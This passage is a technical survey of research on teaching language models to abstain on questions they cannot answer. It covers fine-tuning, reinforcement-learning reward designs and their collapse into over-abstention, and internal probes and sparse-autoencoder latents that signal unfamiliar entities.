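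One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the model produces. If the model never abstained without the instruction, training had no abstentions to reward on those prompts. The zero also doesn't prove that training reduced abstention, because the model may have answered all such questions beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Moon's fine-tuned model was similarly fragile, since asking for a short reply stopped most of its abstentions.

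Training can avoid the dependence on an instruction, at least for one kind of question. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to twenty cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the initial rate. The procedure uses two copies of the same model.

1. One copy stays fixed. It sees the problem and an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't.
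2. The other copy sees only the problem and writes 32 replies.
3. At every token of those replies, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the next token. They then adjust the second copy to bring its probabilities closer to those of the first.

For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$, the quantity to reduce is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

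where $\pi_\theta$ is the copy in training, $\pi_0$ is the fixed copy and $c$ is the instruction. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Nobody has to label the problem as unanswerable.

After ten such updates, Li and Gu tested the model on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. Their percentages for Qwen3-4B correspond to these counts.

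| | Correct abstentions, out of 404 | Correct answers, out of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instruction | 190 | 308 |
| Original model with the instruction | 302 | 307 |
| Trained on one problem, no instruction | 348 | 296 |

Training produced 46 more correct abstentions and 11 fewer correct answers than leaving the instruction in the prompt. On unanswerable graduate-level science questions, the trained model abstained 72.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as before. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the problem and trained on that version instead, abstention on unanswerable questions did not improve, so the omission evidently matters.

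Li and Gu's method never shows the instruction to the model being trained, so the model can't learn to depend on it. This may explain the contrast with Wang and colleagues.

However, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse after training than with the instruction. The payphone problem was also an unusually good choice. When Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on each of six other problems, overall accuracy was 67% to 84%, compared with 87% for the payphone problem. Their rule for picking a training problem ranked the payphone problem 541st out of 599. More importantly, the test concerns missing premises. A careful reader can see that the payphone problem lacks a number, but cannot tell from a question about Kalai's birthday whether a model has learned the date.

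### Training on new facts

A developer who wants a model to know about recent events or a company's contracts can fine-tune it on questions and answers about them. Every example teaches the model to confidently answer a question it previously couldn't answer, which is what Zhang and colleagues objected to in ordinary instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also stop it from abstaining on unrelated questions. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before that date, and it responded that it was not aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on a set of invented business contracts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." A version fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves,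 answered Ringo Starr.

Shen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning moves the activations on unknown questions away from where they used to trigger abstention. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the tendency to abstain can't change much unless the final activations on those questions move a lot. However, activations could move a lot without affecting abstention.

Their method, SEAT, adds two restrictions to fine-tuning. The first is sparse updating: a random 80% of the weights stay frozen and only the rest can change. The second restriction concerns names. Suppose a training question asks for the address of the invented company Wnzatj SAS. SEAT makes a copy of the question with another random name in place of the company's, and penalises the model if its reply to the copy departs from what the original model would have said, which is normally that it has no information about such a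 company. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a question with a replaced name and $\gamma$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. The model has to attach the new address to one company and keep admitting ignorance about the others.

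To measure how much abstention remained after training, Shen and colleagues asked 187 questions about invented things, such as the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it admitted ignorance and referred to the content of the question. The columns give the abstention rate of Llama 3 8B after training on each of three sets of new facts.

| | Invented contracts | Invented authors | News from 2025 |
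|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Replay | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

All four methods taught the model nearly all the new facts. Replay, which mixes examples of abstention into the training data, was the strongest alternative. Results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with SEAT at 99% or above. Both restrictions contribute. On the contracts, sparse updating alone preserved 80.6% abstention and the name penalty alone preserved 63%. R-Tuning's score may be unfairly low, because the version that Shen and colleagues describe has the model answer first and express doubt afterwards.

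Models trained with SEAT still answered 99% of well-known factual questions correctly, so they had not learned to decline everything. But the penalty trains them on invented names, and the main test also asks about invented things, often with a hint such as the word "imaginary". Shen and colleagues tested contract-trained models on the invented authors and author-trained models on the contracts, without such hints, and abstention remained at 91–96%. Those names are still invented, so it remains open how well SEAT preserves abstention on questions about real people whose details the model never learned.

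Ordinary fine-tuning may make a model less likely to act on its internal signal of ignorance without destroying the signal itself. Shen and colleagues found that known and unknown questions overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of final-layer activations after fine-tuning. This overlap doesn't prove that the signal is gone, because a probe can use directions that the plot leaves out. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) fine-tuned a model on HotpotQA and also saw its honesty decline, but newly trained probes could still separate known from unknown questions. Honesty rebounded sharply after only 60 steps of refusal-aware training, which is easier to explain if much of the signal survives.

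### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers commonly train them by rewarding correct final answers. These steps might help a model notice when a question has no answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not stated. Other questions rest on false premises, depend on personal opinion, have unclear intent or have no agreed answer. Only the questions about events after a model's training resemble the main concern here, which is facts a model has not learned. The benchmark also defines abstention broadly, to include partial answers and caveats.

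The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than its parent model. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

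Tülu 3 is an open model with published intermediate versions, which help show how each stage of training affected abstention. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased it, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, reduced it. Here too, answers are graded right or wrong, but the scores directly change the model's weights. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers pushes models to commit to an answer.

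The models often detect the problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. In Li and Gu's tests, Qwen3-4B answered in more than 40% of the cases where it had identified a missing premise, typically by inventing a value for the missing number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

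A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models on AbstentionBench, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. Together with Li and Gu's ten updates, this suggests that reasoning training suppresses abstention on flawed questions more than it removes the ability to recognise them. There is less evidence that this holds for facts a model never learned, because those questions have no missing premise for the reasoning to find.

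## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining

Rewarding only correct final answers made reasoning models abstain less, since "I don't know" received no more reward than a wrong answer. Several groups have added a separate reward for abstaining to this kind of training. Unlike refusal-aware fine-tuning, the basic version doesn't require sorting questions into known and unknown beforehand. The model writes several replies to each question, and the mix of correct answers, errors and abstentions determines whether it learns to answer or decline.

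### Turning rewards into advantages

Most of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of $G$ replies to one question, a judge gives each reply a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

The result is the reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A second term, the KL penalty, helps keep the model close to where it started.

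Suppose a model gives four replies to a question, three wrong answers and one abstention. A binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so all four replies get −1. Every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The mean reward is then −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each error has an advantage of −0.58.

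Binary rewards discourage abstention, however. If one of the other replies is correct, the abstention gets −0.58, the same as the errors. Because abstaining is sometimes penalized and never rewarded, the model gradually stops doing it.

With ternary rewards, the group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by $G$. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when the reverse is true. For example, the abstention gets +0.30 in a group with one correct answer, two wrong answers and one abstention, but −0.30 if two answers are correct and one is wrong.

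### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this ternary reward to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. It tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages over the four sets without documents.

| Share of all questions | Llama, correct / wrong / declined | Qwen, correct / wrong / declined |
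|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32% / 53% / 15% | 23% / 61% / 16% |
| R-Tuning | 20% / 34% / 47% | 10% / 11% / 79% |
| Binary reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 29% / 71% / 1% |
| Ternary reward (TruthRL) | 31% / 21% / 49% | 19% / 13% / 69% |

The ternary reward lowered Llama's share of correct answers by about 6 points compared with the binary reward, and its share of wrong answers by 43 points. R-Tuning made Llama answer nearly the same share of questions as the ternary reward did (about 53% against 51%), but 63% of those answers were wrong, against 40% with the ternary reward. However, R-Tuning is easier to beat than a good confidence filter that answers the same share of questions.

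Under the binary reward, abstention fell to nearly zero early in training. Under the ternary reward it continued, and its share rose on questions whose groups contained only errors and abstentions but fell on those whose groups had at least one correct answer. Wei and colleagues call groups with a correct answer "anti-abstention" groups, although the formula still favours abstaining when a group has one correct answer and two errors. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the trained Llama declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

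TruthRL's learned abstention also carried over to school mathematics better than R-Tuning's. On the GSM8K test, the R-Tuned model declined to answer 91% of the problems and solved 2%, while the TruthRL model declined 3% and solved 85%.

Sampling fresh replies throughout training, as TruthRL does, seems to help. Wei and colleagues found that, with documents in the prompt, Llama answered 51% of questions wrongly after training on fixed preference pairs, compared with 19% after TruthRL. Renewing the pairs helped for three rounds, but further renewal made results worse.

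The choice of grader matters at least as much. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to grade the replies. When they used a simple rule-based grader instead, the trained model answered no questions correctly, got 4% wrong and declined the rest. Strict graders miss some correct answers, which would make many groups of replies appear to contain only errors and abstentions.

### Does the abstention reward set coverage?

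In principle, a developer could choose how cautious the model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. Let a correct answer earn +1, an error −1 and an abstention $r$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from answering, so it should answer if

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A reward of +0.5 for abstaining gives a threshold of 0.75, a reward of 0 gives 0.5, and a reward of −0.5 gives 0.25. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the matched-coverage comparison, retrained three models with each of these rewards on three datasets.

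| Abstention reward | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions | Coverage, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47% | 46% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 51% | 43% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 38% |

Qwen's coverage barely changed, and Llama's moved in the wrong direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by no more than five points across the three rewards.

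Coverage could stay flat even if the models followed the threshold. A model that is nearly certain to be right on some questions and nearly certain to be wrong on the others should decline the same questions at 0.25 and at 0.75. But a model that followed a threshold of 0.75 and judged its chances correctly would be right on at least 75% of the questions it answered. With the reward of +0.5, Qwen was right on only 62% of the Natural Questions it answered.

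Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried abstention rewards closer to the reward for an error. At $r = -1$, where an abstention earns as much as an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. At $r = -0.9$, it should still have answered any question on which it had more than a 5% chance of being right, but coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further changed little.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain the jump. In the earlier group of three errors and one abstention, setting $r = -0.9$ means the abstention earns only 0.1 more than an error. But the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to that gap, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Whenever a group contains only two kinds of reply, the size of the gap between their rewards cancels out. The value of $r$ matters only in groups that contain all three kinds.

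The response to $r$ was much stronger in other experiments. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, to which they added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option.

| Abstention reward | Granite-3.3-2B declines | Qwen3-4B declines |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
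| +0.3 | 100% | 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, but the differences are too large to be noise. Zero abstention at −0.5 even matches the formula, because the threshold is 0.25 and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Guessing may also explain why the reward had more effect here. A group of eight blind guesses contains a correct answer 90% of the time, so groups with all three kinds of reply should be common. Abstention also rose with the reward when Wei and colleagues trained Llama with documents in the prompt. It declined 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions at rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5.

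A model's behavior before training can override the reward. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so at $r = -0.25$ there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to abstain on problems it had got wrong, its abstention rate after reinforcement learning ranged from 5% at $r = -0.95$ to 96% at $r = 0$. The same fine-tuning had the opposite effect on MedMCQA, where abstention stayed between 4% and 8% for every reward from −0.5 to +0.1.

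In some setups, a developer can therefore change coverage by adjusting the abstention reward, but has to retrain the model for each value and then measure coverage, which the formula doesn't predict.

### The abstention trap

Granite collapsed at a reward of +0.3, abstaining 100% of the time. Once every reply in every group is "I don't know", all advantages are zero, so the reward no longer changes the model.

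*KARL* traces the start of this process to groups of sampled replies that contain only errors and abstentions. It sampled eight replies per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Groups with a single kind of reply, or with only correct and wrong answers, don't directly affect abstention. Among the rest, groups with only errors and abstentions were the most common. In these, abstaining has a positive advantage for any $r$ above the reward for an error. Early in training, this pushes the model strongly toward abstaining in general, before it has learned to answer the questions it could get right.

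Rewarding abstention didn't always make the model decline every question. Llama trained on Natural Questions with the ternary reward lost accuracy early at batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, but it rapidly reached 100% abstention only at 64. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes earlier work in which the model abstained too much only temporarily under one penalty for errors, but declined everything under a harsher one.

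Search agents, which look up documents over several steps before answering, can collapse even faster into declining almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining, so the agent should answer whenever its probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $r$. With $r = 0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B ended up declining 99.9% of the questions. A model that has not yet learned to search fails most of the time, and declining is much easier than searching. After the same model was fine-tuned on 5,000 example searches, the share of questions it declined rose gradually from 24% to 44% as $r$ increased from 0.2 to 0.8.

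### The collapse law

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that, under certain conditions, the KL penalty doesn't prevent a model from collapsing into declining every question, even though such a model is very far from one that answered nearly everything.

They write the model's probability of answering a question as $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a penalty of $L$ for errors, answering again has the expected score $m = p - L(1-p)$. If the starting model had the score $v_0$ and the KL penalty has strength $\beta$, training changes $v$ in proportion to

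$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

Inside the square brackets, $m$ is the push from the reward and $\beta(v - v_0)$ is the pull back toward the starting model. The factor in front multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. So as the model stops answering, both the reward and the penalty meant to bring it back lose their influence.

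This wouldn't matter if every question had its own $v$. The bracket is zero at $v = v_0 + m/\beta$, so with a weak KL penalty the model would answer exactly the questions with a positive expected score. Collapse needs three conditions together:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- The questions share one internal readout with a limited range, so a push to decline hard questions also affects easy ones.
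- Abstaining is something the model chooses to do during training.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 90% chance on the other 30%. With a penalty of 1, answering everything scores $0.7 \times (-0.6) + 0.3 \times 0.8 = -0.18$ per question. Answering only the easy questions would score 0.24, and declining everything scores 0. If training mostly lowers one offset that all the questions share, the model's score moves from −0.18 toward 0 and the model stops answering the easy questions too. The average reward rises throughout, roughly as $-1/t$ in training time $t$, so a developer watching the reward would think training was going well.

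Dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion. Once a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In a group of eight, the advantage is ±2.65, even if the penalty for an error is set to 9 points. The effective penalty becomes 1 and the effective threshold 0.5, so a developer who wanted a threshold of 0.9 would be training the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right.

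Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with TriviaQA and PopQA questions, mixed to meet the first condition. The model's first token had to be either "answer" or "refuse", so they could directly read the probability of answering. Their training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, so this step couldn't cause the collapse. On 500 new questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

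A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then began to answer again, and the median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. This was a single run, but it shows that a collapse is not always permanent.

To explain why TruthRL still succeeded, Che and colleagues point out that it already uses a penalty of 1, so the distortion from the standard deviation changes nothing. They also think its training data probably don't meet the first condition. That is plausible when the model has retrieved documents. With them, Llama answered 49% of CRAG questions correctly and 44% wrongly before training, so answering gained points on average.

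This explanation doesn't cover the runs of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who trained without documents. On PopQA, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was wrong more than half the time even on the 37% of answers it was most confident in, so answering everything would surely have lost points. Training with the ternary reward made the model very cautious, but it still answered about 20% of the questions, perhaps because a real network can separate easy questions from hard ones better than the shared readout in the theory allows. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and what to say. They also haven't tested free-form refusals.

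### Making the reward depend on the question

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the eight replies in a group is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and an error earns −1. The current replies determine whether a question is labeled answerable, so the label changes as the model learns. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar reward with labels fixed before training, and it did worse than the plain ternary reward.

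Training runs in two stages to avoid the trap. In the first stage, half the questions use the binary reward, under which the model learns nothing from groups made up of errors and abstentions, and the other half use KARL's reward. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. The first stage needs both rewards. When it used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

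These are the results on Natural Questions, without documents.

| Correct / wrong, share of all questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits abstention | 38.7% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 24.2% |

KARL gives more correct answers than the ternary reward but also more wrong ones. For Llama, KARL is the better choice if the penalty for an error is below 1.5. For Qwen, the break-even penalty is only 0.75, so with a penalty of 1 the ternary model would score 6.8 and the KARL model 2.1. *KARL* ranks its own method first with a reliability score that weights errors by how often the model answers. On biomedical questions that neither model had trained on, KARL gave Llama 19 points more correct answers than the ternary reward and under 6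 points more errors.

Part of the difference comes from KARL's lower threshold for answering. If a model has an 8% chance of being right, a group of eight answers has nearly an even chance of containing a correct one, in which case KARL penalises abstaining. The ternary reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Smaller groups miss more of the questions that the model can sometimes answer. With groups of four instead of eight, Llama's correct answers fell to 32%.

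Zhang, Fan and colleagues use a finer scale for their search agent. They first measure how often it answers each training question correctly. With that success rate $p$, raised to at least 0.05, the basic reward for abstaining is

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ makes the agent bolder. At $\gamma = 1$ answering pays if $p$ is above 0.5, and at $\gamma = 0.2$ if it is above about 0.25. They also lower the reward whenever the agent declines more often than these success rates predict, and raise it when the agent declines less often. This feedback acts on the abstention rate directly, which a fixed reward doesn't do.

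It gave better control over how often the agent abstained. Starting from the fine-tuned agent, lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.125 steadily reduced abstention from 38% to 12.5%. Without the fine-tuning, no setting led to collapse. The agent's choice of which questions to answer improved less. At $\gamma = 0.25$ it answered 77.5% of questions with a risk of 34%, while with a fixed reward of 0.2 it answered 76% with a risk of 35%.

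### Changing the advantage

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward and changes only the advantage of abstentions. After GRPO computes each abstention's advantage, TIAR adds $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are correct.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues adjust the abstention's advantage rather than its reward because all the replies in a group share one mean and standard deviation, so changing one reward changes every reply's advantage. In the group with one correct answer, two errors and one abstention, $\hat p$ is 1/3. Raising the abstention's reward from 0 to 1/3 would lower the correct answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35, so the model would learn less from a rare success. Adding 1/3 to the abstention's advantage raises it from 0.30 to 0.63 and leaves the others unchanged. When they changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell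 by 0.76 points.

The adjustment never reverses the direction of learning, though. An abstention already has a positive advantage when $\hat p$ is below one half and a negative one when it is above, and TIAR increases the magnitude of both. In a group of three errors and one abstention, the abstention's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.73, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that KARL describes as the cause of the trap.

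The measured gains are small. TIAR had a better abstention score than the plain ternary reward on 17 of the 31 subsets of AbstentionBench, and each result comes from one run of 20 training steps. The adjustment worked at full and half size, but abstention and accuracy both collapsed when it was scaled to 0.3, which suggests that training was not very stable. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 15% of Natural Questions with UCPO, another method that recalculates the advantage of abstaining, compared with 51% with the ternary reward.

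### Rewarding confidence instead of abstention

A model can't learn to abstain on every question during training if it always has to answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) requires each reply to contain an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and counts an "unsure" reply as an abstention.

The reward for confidence depends on how many of the model's replies agree. The model gives ten replies to a question, and a second model groups those with the same meaning. A reply marked "sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten share its answer, and one marked "unsure" earns a point if fewer do. If seven replies name one city and three name others, the seven earn a point for "sure" and the three for "unsure". A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from earning points just by repeating itself.

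A serious weakness of this scheme is that it can reinforce confident errors. If all ten replies give the same wrong answer, none earns the reward for correctness, and those that say "sure" earn more than those that say "unsure". Training then makes the model more likely to say "sure" when it repeats a mistake that was already hard to detect.

Training on confidence still transferred well on average. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and used the same kind of reliability score as the GeoDe tests. R-Tuning scored higher than confidence training on ParaRel (79.0 against 74.3) but much lower on TriviaQA (49.5 against 70.8). The R-Tuned model answered only 26% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 62% for the confidence-trained model and 68% for the model before either kind of training.

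Che and colleagues propose a numerical version. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2 .$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when $c$ equals the true chance that the answer is right. The developer applies a threshold to $c$ only after training, so they can change coverage without retraining the model.

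The bonus $\alpha$ for correctness has to be greater than 1. Without the bonus, a model that accurately reports its probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $1 - p(1-p)$. This is 0.79 at $p = 0.3$ but 0.91 at $p = 0.1$, so the model could get a higher reward by answering hard questions wrong more reliably. With $\alpha = 2$, the expected rewards are 1.39 at $p = 0.3$ and 1.11 at $p = 0.1$.

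With this reward and the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, coverage for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, Che and colleagues read the models' confidence from their activations with a linear probe, and they haven't tested whether the method works when a model has to write its own confidence as a number.

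## Signals of not knowing inside the model

In the confidence training that Che and colleagues tested, a probe estimated each model's confidence from its activations. This works only if the activations contain a usable signal of whether the model can answer. That signal might be present as soon as the model has processed the question, which would let a system abstain without first generating a false answer. The signal would have to distinguish questions the model answers correctly from questions it gets wrong, which is different from, and often harder than, distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones or real names from invented ones.

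### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the activation $x$ at the last token of each. The label $y$ is 1 if the model cannot answer the question and 0 if it can. The usual method, logistic regression, converts the activation into a probability that the question is unknown,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

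$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big] + c\,\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to unknown questions and low ones to known questions. The last term penalises large weights, which helps keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training questions.

A probe can match its training labels by accident, which is a serious problem because each activation contains so many numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers, so a probe trained on 100 questions could almost certainly match any labels perfectly, even labels chosen by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore score a probe on questions it was not trained on. Roy, Misra and colleagues (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) split 500 questions into five parts, trained a probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

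The usual score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe ranks a random unknown question above a random known one. The AUROC depends heavily on the direction chosen. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, each averaging 1 higher for unknown questions than for known ones. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5. The mean-difference direction weights them equally, so the noise in the first number obscures the difference in the second. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing each number's weight by its variance gives the second number 16 times the weight of the first and raises the AUROC to 0.93.

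Sadeghi and Becker build their probes on this principle. With $\Delta\mu$ for the mean difference and $\Sigma$ for the variation within the classes, their direction is

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the variation counts. When they tested it on true and false answers in Gemma-3-12B, the best direction of this kind had an AUROC of 0.97, and the plain mean difference had 0.60.

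### What an AUROC means for catching unknown questions

To act on a probe's score, a developer has to choose a threshold and flag every question above it. A natural way to choose one is to fix the false-alarm rate $f$, which is the share of known questions that the probe flags by mistake. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of unknown questions caught is

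$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75, halfway between guessing and perfection, misses most unknown questions unless it also flags many known ones. If 200 of 1,000 questions are unknown and the developer lets the detector flag 10% of the known ones, it catches 74 unknown questions and flags 80 known ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

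### Latents that respond to familiar and unfamiliar entities

Ferrando and colleagues did not train a probe. They searched among the latents of existing sparse autoencoders for ones that already separate known from unknown entities. Their data covered 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They read the activation at the last token of each name and gave every latent a score,

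$$s = (\text{share of unknown entities that activate it}) - (\text{share of known entities that activate it}),$$

with the sign reversed when they looked for a latent that detects known entities.

Ferrando and colleagues wanted a latent that works for all four types of entity, so a latent's overall score is the lowest of its four scores. For example, if 80% of unknown players and 10% of known players activate a latent, it scores 0.7 for players, but if it scores only 0.2 for cities, its overall score is 0.2. This rules out latents that respond only to obscure basketball players. The researchers also dropped latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. They found suitable latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the best ones in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activates the top known-entity latent, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates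 the top unknown-entity latent.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later retested both latents on the 800 entities in the held-out test set, which played no part in selecting the latents. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over the four entity types, the AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. By the formula above, the known-entity latent would catch about 63% of unknown entities at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the unknown-entity latent about 36%. These figures are rough because a latent is often exactly zero and its values don't follow a normal distribution. Low activation of the known-entity latent appears to be a better sign of an unfamiliar entity than high activation of the unknown-entity latent. The test was also easier than real use, because the labels leave out entities on which the model got exactly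 one attribute right.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have learned about.

| Share of new song titles that activate the latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for known entities | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Latent for unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The pattern is as expected, but the unknown-entity latents fail to activate on between a quarter and a half of the titles. Some of these failures may not be mistakes, since a new song can share its title with an old one, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training text.

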